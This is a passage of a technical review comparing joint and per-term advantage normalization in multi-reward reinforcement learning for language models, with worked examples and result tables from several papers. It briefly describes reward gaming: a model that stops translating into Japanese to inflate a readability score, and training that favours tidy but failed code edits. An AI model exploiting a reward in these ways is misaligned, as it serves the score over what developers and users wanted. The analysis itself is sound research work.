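Although the nominal weights are equal throughout, the tests' share of the influence ranges from 7% to 96%. The tests start with almost all the influence under joint normalization and half under per-term normalization, but by a pass rate of 0.99 the judge has 93% under both. Without division by the standard deviation, the tests still have nearly half at that pass rate, because groups in which only the judge's scores vary produce small advantages.

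Real prompts differ in difficulty, so a batch usually mixes all these cases. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems with recorded solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B. With eight rollouts per problem, 44% of groups would be all-pass or all-fail, and with 64 rollouts, 17% would be. In their simulated training run, which started from the same solve rates, this share rose toward 100% as the model learned to solve the problems.

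### Solved and hopeless prompts

In an all-pass or all-fail group the tests drop out, and under joint normalization any remaining variation in the judge's scores produces full-size advantages.

In the coding example with four passes and four fails, a difference of 0.2 in judge score produced a difference of 0.39 in advantage. If seven of the eight rollouts pass, the same difference in score produces a difference in advantage of between 0.53 and 0.65, depending on how the judge rated the failing rollout. If all eight pass, it produces a difference of 2, the same as between passing and failing in an evenly split group with no judge.

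In all of these groups, per-term normalization turns the 0.2 gap into 2, and dropping the division leaves it at 0.2. Only joint normalization makes the judge's influence depend on the test results.

This may be what a developer wants for a solved prompt, since all the repairs work and the judge can score the one-line fix above the one with 60 extra lines. A group in which every attempt fails is more worrying. Suppose eight attempts all miss the bug, and the judge gives 0.8 to four small, tidy edits and 0.6 to four larger ones that were closer to a solution. The tidy edits get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the model learns to produce failed edits that the judge scores highly.

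Such prompts are common when the tasks are hard for the model. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters earned no reward at all on 46% of prompts in MATH, a standard training set, and on 83% in the harder DAPO-MATH. One epoch of GRPO training lowered these figures only to 40% and 78%.

VeriGate also reports that learned scores are least trustworthy on hard problems. Ratings from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, matched the correctness of answers reasonably well on MATH problems, but many correct solutions on DAPO-MATH got low ratings. Joint normalization would therefore amplify the learned score on the prompts where it is likely to be wrong. VeriGate nevertheless uses the step ratings, but only on all-fail groups, because the verifier cannot distinguish between their rollouts. Mixed groups use only the verifier's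 reward, and all-pass groups get no reward-driven update. A developer who mainly wants to protect user intent could reasonably do the reverse and use the judge only to compare rollouts that already pass.

### A rare penalty

Suppose one rollout in a group of eight edits a file outside the request and gets a penalty. Per-term normalization gives it a standardized score of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 100. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training recommender systems, derives the opposite case, in which one rollout scores slightly above seven equal ones. That rollout gets +2.47 however small the difference, using the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1 instead of n.

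The standardized penalty depends on how many of the eight rollouts are penalized. It is −1.73 for each penalized rollout if there are two, −1 if there are four, and zero if all eight are penalized. Every rule discussed so far subtracts the group mean, so under any of them a penalty for something the model does in every rollout has no effect on the update.

Under joint normalization, the size of the penalty matters a great deal, even for rollouts that did not incur it. The next table shows a case with four passing and four failing rollouts, where one passing rollout incurs the penalty and all weights equal 1.

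| Size of penalty | Pass, no penalty | Fail | Pass with penalty | Gap between pass and fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | −1.00 | – | 2.00 |
| 1 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 2.07 |
| 4 | +0.82 | 0 | −2.45 | 0.82 |
| 10 | +0.56 | +0.24 | −2.62 | 0.32 |
| 100 | +0.40 | +0.36 | −2.65 | 0.03 |
| Any size, per-term | +1.38 | −0.62 | −1.65 | 2.00 |

A penalty of 10 shrinks the gap in advantage between an ordinary pass and a fail from 2 to 0.32. It also gives the failing rollouts a positive advantage, so the optimizer makes them more likely. This happens because one very bad total pulls the group mean below theirs, which in this group occurs for any penalty above 4. At a penalty of 100, the update pushes the model toward anything but the offense and carries almost no information about the bug.

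A developer who sets a very large penalty to make a prohibition absolute loses some of the training signal about the task. The amount lost depends on how often rollouts incur the penalty. If 1% of rollouts incur it, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one penalized rollout. If 5% incur it, about 34% of groups do.

Dropping the division preserves the one-point gap between pass and fail at any penalty size. But with a penalty of 10, the failing rollouts still get +0.75. The offending rollout gets −8.25, compared with ±0.5 for an ordinary pass or fail, so a few such rollouts could dominate a batch.

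Per-term normalization protects the test signal, but it makes small penalties too strong. With equal weights, a passing rollout that loses 0.1 points for a formatting slip scores −1.65, below the failing rollouts at −0.62. Joint normalization would have kept it far above them. Under per-term normalization, a developer can control the severity of a rare penalty only through its weight. In this group, a passing rollout with the penalty ranks below a failing one if the penalty's weight is above 0.66.

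### Judge scores that barely differ

A judge's scores may also become more alike as the model improves. Suppose the judge's two scores in the coding example move from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.78 and 0.80. Their standard deviation falls to 0.01, so per-term normalization multiplies the scores by 100, and a difference of 0.02 offsets a failed test, as a difference of 0.2 did before. With joint normalization, the 0.02 difference becomes only 0.04 in this group, compared with 2.00 for a pass. In a solved group, however, joint normalization also scales the 0.02 difference up to 2.

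Spreads do shrink in practice. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains a model on rubric scores and also trains the generator that writes the rubrics. The share of groups with no spread stayed at about a quarter during training, but the average standard deviation within a group fell steadily from 0.073. The paper concludes that the reward was becoming harder to use even where it had not collapsed.

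The same problem arises when a judge score is the only reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The paper's method subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed factor of 6, so the highest and lowest advantages are ±3 in the first group and ±0.3 in the second. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* analyzes the related option of dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which also keeps advantages small in a group with closely spaced rewards.

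Whether to widen a small gap between scores depends on what caused it. If a judge rates two working repairs 0.78 and 0.80, the gap may reflect a small but real difference in how well they followed the request. The repairs may also be equally good, in which case the update favors one of them by chance.

### Noise that outranks a real difference

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents two groups of four rollouts in which small random variation in one reward term outweighs a real difference in another. The first group shows this failure under joint normalization and the second under per-term normalization. In both groups, the model has nearly mastered the first term, so the remaining variation in that term is noise, while the second term has just begun to separate good rollouts from bad.

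The scores in the next table reproduce the reported figures. Only rollout A makes real progress on the second term, and rollout B has the luckiest score on the first. C and D have identical scores.

| Rollout | First term | Second term | Joint | Per-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First group* | | | | |
| A | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 | +0.32 |
| B | 1.00 | 0 | +1.63 | +0.84 |
| C and D | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
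| *Second group* | | | | |
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | +1.71 | +0.32 |
| B | 1.00 | 0 | −0.34 | +0.84 |
| C and D | 0.95 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.58 |

In the first group, A scores 0.03 below average on the first term and 0.03 above average on the second, so the two cancel in the total. Joint normalization gives an advantage of zero to A and +1.63 to B, which was merely lucky.

In the second group, A's lead on the second term is ten times as large, and joint normalization ranks A first. Per-term normalization puts B ahead of A because it scales up noise of ±0.05 on the first term to ±1.41, nearly as much as the +1.73 it gives A for the second term.

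Per-term normalization produces the same advantages in both groups because it does not account for the size of A's lead. It therefore also ranks B first in the first group, though it at least gives A a positive advantage there. Without the division, the first group's order would still be wrong, but its largest advantage would be 0.02, compared with 0.25 in the second group, so the mistake would hardly affect the batch. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* gives a similar four-rollout example where per-term normalization favors a rollout with a lower correctness score because that rollout did better on a nearly perfect format term.

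He and colleagues observed terms maturing at different times in a real run, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call tools under joint normalization with equal weights. The correctness score leveled off after 25 to 30 steps. The format score stayed near zero while correctness was rising, and improved only later. (In other training runs, format scores often reach their maximum first.)

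The argument assumes that any variation left in a mastered term is noise. That is plausible for a judge whose scores vary between 0.94 and 1.00, but wrong for a penalty that one rollout in a hundred incurs for deleting a user's file. The penalty term also looks nearly mastered, but its few low scores are exactly what the developer wants the model to learn from. *SAW* gives less weight to a term whose spread is small relative to its mean, so it reduces the weight of the penalty as well as the judge's score.

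### How noise grows as the spread shrinks

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models a judge score as true quality plus random error. If true quality varies across rollouts with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.02, the error accounts for 4% of the variance in the scores. If training narrows the standard deviation of true quality to 0.01 and the error stays the same, the error accounts for 80%. Per-term normalization gives the judge term the same total variance in both cases. With equal weights and an uncorrelated test term, random error therefore grows from 2% to 40% of the variance in the combined advantage.

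*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* concludes that dividing by the standard deviation helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. In its experiments, dropping the division raised both the quality and diversity of responses when the reward was learned, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a related bound. Let $\hat g$ be the update estimated from $G$ rollouts of a prompt, $g$ the update that infinitely many rollouts would give, $s$ the gradient of a rollout's log-probability, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the reward. When the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the reward,

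$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s\rVert^2 .$$

The middle factor is the noise's share of the reward variance, which rose from 4% to 80% above. Wang and colleagues describe this minimum error as growing in inverse proportion to the reward variance. That is correct for a fixed amount of noise, but the growth is limited because the reward variance includes the noise. The noise's share therefore cannot exceed 100%, which it reaches when the rollouts do not differ in true quality.

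The bound is proved for a single reward, but it also applies to the total reward under joint normalization, where it explains why solved prompts are a problem. When half the rollouts pass, the tests add 0.25 to the variance, and the judge's error from the example makes up only 0.16% of the total variance. When every rollout passes, only the judge's variance remains, and the error's share rises to 80%. Under per-term normalization, the judge's standardized scores are as noisy when half the rollouts pass as when all of them do.

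A second theorem limits the ratio of signal to noise in a prompt's update to $\sqrt{G}$ times $\operatorname{sd}(R)/\sigma$. This bound is loose, since with eight rollouts it is 2.8 even when the scores are pure noise and the true ratio is zero. The same proof works with the standard deviation of true quality in place of $\operatorname{sd}(R)$, which lowers the bound to zero in this case. Dividing all of a prompt's advantages by the same number scales signal and noise equally, so it doesn't change the ratio. The division does harm when prompts are combined in a batch, because a prompt whose rollouts barely differ in true quality then contributes as much as one whose rollouts differ a lot.

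Wang and colleagues tested how much the spread of rewards matters on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They sorted prompts by reward variance and trained four models, each on a different quarter. Success rates were 21.1% and 19.5% for the two quarters with the most variance, and 10.7% and 11.0% for the two with the least. This shows that models learn less from low-variance prompts, but not that the division is the cause, because such prompts also contain fewer differences to learn from.

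Their comparison of algorithms is somewhat more informative on that point. Discarding the low-variance prompts raised success by an average of 2.4 points over four tasks under GRPO, going by the individual task results, and by 0.8 points under Dr. GRPO, which does not divide advantages by the group's spread. That fits the idea that the division amplifies noise. But the largest gain, 6.9 points, came with PPO, which does not use that division either, so low-variance prompts must also do harm in other ways. Wang and colleagues point to the terms in the training objective that keep the model close to its starting point and its outputs varied, which act at the same strength on every prompt and dominate when the reward signal is weak.

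High variance does not guarantee a useful signal either. In a test on another puzzle with increasing randomness in the environment, discarding low-variance prompts helped up to 50% randomness, but the benefit disappeared at 80% to 100%, where much of the variance was noise.

### Keeping only the order of the scores

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, respond to the unreliable size of reward-model scores by using only their order. GOPO (Group Ordinal Policy Optimization) ranks the rollouts in a group and spaces their advantages evenly from +2 to −2:

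$$A_i=2-\frac{4(\rho_i-1)}{G-1},$$

where $\rho_i$ is the rollout's rank, with 1 the best. For eight rollouts, the advantages are 2, 1.43, 0.86, 0.29 and their negatives, whatever the scores were.

Experiments compared GOPO with GRPO on summarization, chat and instruction following, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 judged pairs of summaries and chat responses from the two methods. At the end of training, it chose GOPO's output in 49% to 59% of comparisons, depending on the model, task and sampling temperature, and in 54% on average. GOPO also learned faster. In the 8-billion-parameter summarization run, it needed 100 steps to match the best validation reward that GRPO reached in 200. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, it reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints.

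Part of GOPO's speed may come from larger updates rather than better information. Choi and colleagues show that its mean squared advantage is $4(G+1)/(3(G-1))$ times GRPO's, or 1.71 times for the eight rollouts they used. They acknowledge that this moves the model away from its starting point faster. A fairer test of ranking would scale both sets of advantages to the same size.

Ranking does not remove noise. When ranked, eight judge scores between 0.78 and 0.80 produce advantages from +2 to −2. Choi and colleagues say they intend to amplify small differences as long as the order is reliable. The order may often be unreliable, since judges in the Qwen Team's web-page study matched the human verdict in well under half of head-to-head comparisons. Ranking the totals in the first *SAW* group would also leave the lucky rollout B in first place.

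Ranking does help with a large, rare penalty. GOPO's experiments use a single reward model, but a developer could also rank the total of several terms. In the earlier group, where one passing rollout has a penalty of 10, the other passing rollouts would get an advantage of +1.43, the failing ones −0.57 and the penalized one −2. The gap between pass and fail is 2, compared with 0.32 under joint normalization, and it would be the same for a penalty of 100. These figures assume that tied rollouts share the average of their places. If the software broke ties arbitrarily, rollouts with identical results would get different advantages.

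Ranking treats a serious violation like any other last place. Suppose eight rollouts all pass the tests, and the judge gives seven of them scores between 0.79 and 0.80 and the eighth 0.2 because it deleted a file the user wanted to keep. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth about −2.65 and each of the others about +0.38. Ranking gives the eighth −2 and the next-worst −1.43, so a rollout that scored within 0.01 of the best gets nearly the same penalty as the one that deleted the file.

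## Training runs that compare joint and per-term normalization

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 train models with both joint and per-term normalization. Each proposes its own method and reports that it did best overall. Ichihara and colleagues and Liu and colleagues argue for per-term normalization, and their results mostly favor it. The other three papers compare their methods with GDPO, which normalizes each term separately. GDPO did slightly better than joint normalization in some tests and slightly worse in others, and in two runs it left the model far worse than before training.

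### A bandit and a translator

Ichihara and colleagues began with a simulated multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among 50 options, or arms, and learns which is best. Each choice returned three scores that measured the arm's true value with random noise, whose standard deviations were 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively. They also subtracted a tenth of the first score from the second, so the two tended to move in opposite directions. Over five random seeds with eight samples per step, per-term normalization found better arms sooner than joint normalization and Dr. GRPO, which improved the second and third scores slowly or not at all.

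All three scores rank the same arm highest, so the bandit tests how the rules handle noise rather than conflicting goals. For a random sample of arms, the correlation between an arm's true value and its advantage is about 0.30 under joint normalization and 0.91 under per-term normalization. Per-term normalization does well here because the noisiest score also has the largest scale. It would do less well with a noisy judge whose scores are closely spaced.

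In the translation runs, the rewards for accuracy and readability conflict. The team weighted them equally and trained three instruction-tuned models, each with about 3 billion parameters, to translate English into Japanese. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training.

| Model | Rule | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Wins against starting model |
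|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | – |
| | Joint | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| | No division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.40 | 42.6% |
| | Per-term | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | Before training | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.36 | – |
| | Joint | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 66.0% |
| | No division | 0.67 | 0.73 | 1.40 | 68.4% |
| | Per-term | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.45 | 76.8% |
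| Qwen | Before training | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.33 | – |
| | Joint | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 53.0% |
| | No division | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.33 | 69.6% |
| | Per-term | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 88.8% |

Under joint normalization, Llama reached a readability of 0.90 by no longer writing in Japanese. For example, when given a sentence about how technology had changed people's lives, it returned a shorter English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and still got 0.57 for accuracy.

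With equal weights, the reward the developers specified is the sum of the two scores, and joint normalization optimized it better, achieving the highest sum with all three models. But equal weights did not express what the developers wanted. When Llama stopped translating, accuracy fell by only 0.05 while readability rose by 0.23, so the sum rose.

Per-term normalization corrected this because readability varies more than accuracy. Across the texts in the test set, the standard deviation of readability was roughly 2 to 3.5 times that of accuracy, so dividing each term by its standard deviation raises the relative weight of accuracy by about that much. Giving accuracy three times the weight would probably have had a similar effect, which fits the earlier finding that fixed scaling constants also prevented the problem.

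Adding a penalty to the reward helped joint normalization almost as much as switching to per-term normalization did. In an English-to-Chinese version of the test, Llama's output was not Chinese for 14.7% of sentences before training, 68.7% after training with joint normalization, and 5.6% after training with per-term normalization. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, which cut the two rates after training to 1.2% and 0.6%. The penalty also raised the jointly normalized model's win rate against its starting model from 33.2% to 71.5%, while the per-term model's rose from 71.7% to 74.0%. Most of the benefit of per-term normalization in this test therefore came from compensating for a reward that did not adequately penalize output in the wrong language.

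The win rates need some caution because per-term Qwen won 88.8% of its comparisons although both of its scores were within 0.01 of where they started. GPT-4o-mini's choices must have depended on something that neither reward measured. The problem was milder in larger models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, joint normalization raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 without lowering accuracy. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.57 under joint normalization and rose to 0.62 under per-term normalization. The paper doesn't report how many training runs were done for translation.

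### GDPO on tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues ran the best-replicated comparison, with five training runs per method. They trained two Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models to call software tools, using 4,000 examples, 100 steps and four rollouts per prompt. The two reward terms had equal weights, but the correctness score has a range of six points and the format score a range of one. The researchers report averages on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark for tool use.

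| Model | Rule | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | Joint | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | No division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | Before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | Joint | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The training settings came from an earlier project that used GRPO, so they probably did not favor GDPO. But the accuracy gains of 2.6 and 1.7 points are modest, and the benchmark averages do not include any measure of how much the five runs differed.

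The wider range of the correctness score cannot by itself explain the 0% for format, because joint normalization and the undivided rule have the same trade-off rate. The difference probably comes from groups where all four rollouts are equally correct. In those groups, joint normalization turns a difference in format into a full-size advantage. Without the division, the same difference stays small compared with the correctness gaps on other prompts.

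In the mathematics runs, a response earned 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models that already wrote long solutions, for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt, and tested them on five benchmarks. The hardest was AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The first results column below shows the average over all five.

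| Model | Rule | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Before training | 51.7% | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| | Joint | 51.8% | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| | GDPO | 55.0% | 29.4% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Before training | 68.0% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| | Joint | 68.3% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| | GDPO | 68.8% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Before training | 71.8% | 63.7% | 71.3% |
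| | Joint | 70.6% | 54.6% | 2.5% |
| | GDPO | 70.9% | 56.9% | 0.1% |

The formulas predict GDPO's better compliance with the limit. Suppose eight of 16 rollouts are correct and one is too long. The length score has a standard deviation of 0.24 and the correctness score 0.50, so under per-term normalization, exceeding the limit lowers a rollout's advantage about twice as much as a wrong answer does. Under joint normalization, the two lower it equally. As violations become rarer across the batch, GDPO still penalizes the remaining ones strongly.

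The trade-off rate does not predict that accuracy would also be higher. GDPO's lead on AIME ranges from 2.3 to 6.3 points, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the lead is 3.2 points for the smallest model and 0.5 and 0.3 for the other two. In the smallest model's joint run, the correctness reward began to fall and the longest responses got longer after about 400 steps. If the benchmark scores come from the end of training, this decline accounts for part of the 3.2-point gap.

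For code, Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 400 steps on up to three reward terms: the fraction of tests passed, a length term that gives reward only if every test passes, and a term for running without errors. With the first two terms, the model trained with GDPO passed 63.4% of tests on average over four benchmarks, and the model trained with joint normalization passed 60.9%. With all three terms, the two models were almost level, at 62.0% and 61.9%, but the GDPO model produced fewer programs with errors (12.8% against 14.2%) and fewer overlong responses (12.1% against 15.5%).

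Under GDPO, adding the extra term coincided with a drop of 1.4 points on the tests. A drop would be expected if each added term reduces the influence of the others, but one this small could easily be chance. The paper does not report the number of runs for mathematics or code.

### Retests by developers of other methods

Jiang et al. compared joint normalization with plain per-term normalization and with GDPO, which adds the batch step. Hu et al. and He et al. compared joint normalization with GDPO only. The table gives average accuracy in percent, which for code is the share of problems where the program passes every test.

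| Test | Model | Before training | Joint | Plain per-term | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 33.3 | 46.3 | 45.4 | 14.7 |
| Tool calling, Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 36.1 | 51.0 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.8 | 58.4 | 44.3 | 60.1 |
| Tool calling, He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.3 | 32.6 | – | 33.8 |
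| | Qwen2.5-3B | 34.6 | 36.3 | – | 35.6 |
| Code, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 23.8 | 26.0 | – | 26.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 32.5 | 35.6 | – | 35.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 41.9 | 43.3 | – | 43.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.6 | 47.3 | – | 48.9 |

Apart from the mathematics runs, GDPO and joint normalization never differ by more than 1.7 points. He et al. averaged results over four evaluation runs, which reduces randomness from testing but not from training. Neither Jiang et al. nor Hu et al. report repeated training runs.

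On the coding benchmark that matches the training data, which has 228 test problems, joint normalization and GDPO were one to three problems apart at all four model sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 36 problems under joint normalization and 37 under GDPO.

The meaning of the coding comparison also depends on whether the GDPO runs applied weights after normalization. The coding reward has seven terms, weighted 0.60 for passing every test, 0.30 for similarity to a reference program, 0.25 for running without errors, 0.20 for speed, and 0.05 each for format, syntax and compilation. Hu and colleagues multiply the scores by these weights before any normalization in their published code for CorrGRPO. If the GDPO runs used the same weighted scores and no further weights, per-term normalization would have canceled the weights, and passing every test would have counted no more than correct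 formatting. Their formula for GDPO allows weights after normalization, but they do not say whether the runs used any.

Three of the papers report nearly the same tool-calling experiment, with the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, training data source and benchmark (BFCL). Their results on BFCL's "non-live" section differ widely.

| Source | Before training | Joint | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
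| Liu and colleagues | 30.8% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 47.1% | 79.9% | 82.1% |
| He and colleagues | 35.1% | 35.9% | 35.7% |

Liu and colleagues used version 3 of the benchmark and the other two papers used version 4, but even the scores in those two papers differ by 44 points under joint normalization. Within each paper, scores under joint and per-term normalization differ by at most 2.1 points, so the choice of normalization mattered much less here than the rest of the training and testing setup.

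Jiang and colleagues' setup differed from Liu and colleagues' in at least three known ways. They trained for 500 steps instead of 100, used 16 rollouts per prompt instead of four, and rescaled all scores to the range from 0 to 1. Under joint normalization, the rescaling gives format six times the relative weight it had in Liu and colleagues' runs, but it changes nothing under per-term normalization. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, joint normalization produced the correct format more often than GDPO with the 7-billion-parameter model (76.4% against 68.1%), but GDPO still led with the smaller model (65.9% against 60.5%).

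### The collapse in mathematics

In the mathematics runs by Jiang and colleagues, GDPO reduced the larger model's accuracy from 33.3% to 14.7%, and to zero on the 2025 AIME problems. The GDPO runs probably broke down for some reason other than a trade-off between accuracy and length, although the scores fit the researchers' description of GDPO as sacrificing accuracy for near-perfect length compliance. Before training, 94% of the model's responses were already within the 4,000-token limit. Joint normalization raised this to 98.7% and also raised accuracy by 13 points. Gaining the last 1.3 points of compliance should not require losing more than half of the model's accuracy.

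With plain per-term normalization, accuracy was 38.8% and 45.4%, within a percentage point of joint normalization, and length compliance was almost identical. This is roughly what we would expect from the formulas, because both scores are 0 or 1 and their spreads were not far apart. Over the test responses before training, the standard deviation was 0.44 to 0.47 for accuracy and 0.23 to 0.29 for length. Standardizing each term separately therefore did little harm here, which leaves GDPO's batch step as the possible source of the fault.

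The batch step seems to have ruined two runs, although in theory this is unlikely, because dividing a whole batch by one number changes neither the ranking of rollouts nor the balance between prompts. In tool calling with the 7-billion-parameter model, the step appeared to help a great deal. GDPO, which includes it, reached 60.1%, while per-term normalization without it ended at 44.3%, below the starting model. This fits the convergence failures that Liu and colleagues saw without the step.

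Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch could do harm by magnifying the few differences left in it. That standard deviation includes rollouts whose advantage is zero because every rollout in their group scores the same. Suppose only one group in ten varies, and only in length. With weights of 0.5, as Jiang and colleagues used, the divisor falls to 0.16. A single overlong response in a group of 16 then gets an advantage of −12, compared with −1.9 under plain per-term normalization and −3.9 under joint normalization.

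Liu and colleagues had some protection against this in their own mathematics runs because they discarded groups in which all rollouts had the same total reward and sampled new ones, so fewer zeros entered the batch. The description of the DVAO experiments mentions no such filter, and the training problems there, from the DAPO-Math set, are hard enough that small models often fail every attempt. This explanation is incomplete because AdamW, the optimizer in those runs, adjusts its step to the recent size of the gradients. That largely cancels a lasting change of scale, although sudden changes between batches would still matter.

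A second possible explanation is a difference in software. GDPO also subtracts the batch mean, which is zero if every rollout counts equally. Hu and colleagues allow for implementations that compute batch statistics over tokens, which gives long responses more weight. The mean is then nonzero if long responses tend to have higher or lower advantages, as they may well in an experiment about length. Subtracting it shifts every advantage, even in groups where all rollouts score the same and the update should be zero. If longer responses were more often correct, for example, the mean would be positive and the optimizer would make every rollout in those groups less likely. Jiang and colleagues do not say which average their software used.

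The starting models differ too. Liu and colleagues began with models that already reasoned at length and exceeded the limit on most AIME problems, so the length term trained them to shorten their responses. The Qwen3 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length, wrote about 800 tokens per response. They needed to write more to solve harder problems, and their responses grew most slowly under plain per-term normalization. A strong length term is riskier for such models. This risk cannot fully explain the collapse, because the run with plain per-term normalization balanced the two terms in the same way and did not collapse.

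The failure occurred at both model sizes, so it was probably not a single unlucky run. But it occurred in one team's implementation of a competing method, and no other retest used a similar mathematics setup. The results suggest that GDPO can fail badly under some settings its developers did not use, but the cause remains unknown.

### Gains that may come from update size

The accuracy differences between joint normalization and GDPO are mostly no larger than those between rules with identical trade-off rates. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, DVAO, which differs from joint normalization only in the size of each prompt's update, scored 3.2 and 1.2 points higher in mathematics and 5.6 and 4.6 points higher in tool calling. Those gains must come from update size or from chance. (The row they label "GRPO" is not the right comparison, because those runs trained on accuracy alone.)

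The same question applies to CorrGRPO, which also just multiplies each group's advantages by one number. Hu and colleagues report that it improved the coding average at all four model sizes, by 0.8 to 4.2 points over joint normalization. The largest gain was on the 228 problems, where the 7-billion-parameter model solved 55 instead of 36.

The multiplier in those runs was small. If each of the seven coding scores were 0 for half the rollouts and 1 for the other half, the multiplier would be 0.14 for uncorrelated terms and 0.11 for perfectly correlated ones. CorrGRPO's advantages would then be seven to nine times smaller than under joint normalization. The separate penalty for moving away from the starting model was not scaled down, so it had more influence relative to the rewards. Hu and colleagues observed that the variety of the model's outputs declined more slowly in several settings,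 and they suggest that the extra exploration helps explain the gains. Smaller reward-driven updates could produce the same pattern.

CorrGRPO also changes how much prompts count relative to each other. Suppose that in one group half the programs pass every test and nothing else varies, while in another all pass but half are closer to the reference program by 0.2. Joint normalization gives advantages of ±1 in both groups. CorrGRPO gives ±0.3 in the first and ±0.03 in the second, so passing the tests counts ten times as much as being closer to the reference program. Dr. GRPO would give the same values, because only one term varies in each group. The benefit may therefore come from not dividing by the standard deviation, rather than from CorrGRPO's use of correlations. A run with Dr. GRPO, or with joint advantages rescaled to the same average size, would help separate these explanations, but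 the paper includes neither.

Other results in the paper suggest that plain GRPO was a weak baseline for the largest model. Hu and colleagues also trained that model with CISPO and DAPO, two optimizers that use GRPO's normalized advantages but limit changes to the model differently. Their DAPO runs also filtered out some groups. With GRPO's advantages, the model solved 50 of the 228 problems when trained with CISPO and 46 with DAPO. Switching to CorrGRPO's advantages added seven problems with CISPO and four with DAPO, far fewer than the 19 it added with plain GRPO.

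They also combined CorrGRPO with GDPO in a way that multiplies all advantages in a batch by a single number. This leaves every comparison between rollouts and between prompts unchanged, so it should have almost no effect on training. The score on one benchmark still fell from 79.6% to 77.2%, and the coding average fell from 48.9% to 48.2%. Differences of that size between GDPO and joint normalization are therefore weak evidence about which rule is better.

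In tool calling, CorrGRPO's gains are less likely to come from smaller updates overall. The four scores have wider ranges, and the same calculation gives a multiplier of 0.88 to 0.97. Out of 71 test calls, CorrGRPO got three more completely right than joint normalization did with one model, and one more with each of the other two. It also gained 1.1 to 3.9 points on API-Bank, a separate tool-use benchmark. Hu and colleagues did not test GDPO on this task.

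## Experiments that vary the weights

The most direct way to prioritize one reward term over another is to change its weight. In several experiments, a moderate change barely affected the trained model, while a larger one sometimes ruined it. Some researchers have therefore used rules that adjust the weights during training instead of keeping them fixed.

### A length weight from 1 to 0.25

Liu and colleagues tested whether lowering the weight on length would make a model prioritize correctness over length. They used the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and kept their two mathematics rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The correctness weight was always 1, and the length weight was 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. They then repeated the sweep with a conditional length reward, which a short response earns only if its answer is correct.

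The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks and the share of responses over the limit, both on average and on AIME alone. Before training, accuracy was 68.0%, and 54.2% of responses were over the limit (85.6% on AIME).

| Rule | Length weight | Plain: accuracy | Plain: over limit | Plain: over limit, AIME | Conditional: accuracy | Conditional: over limit | Conditional: over limit, AIME |
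|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1 | 68.3% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 10.7% | 29.2% |
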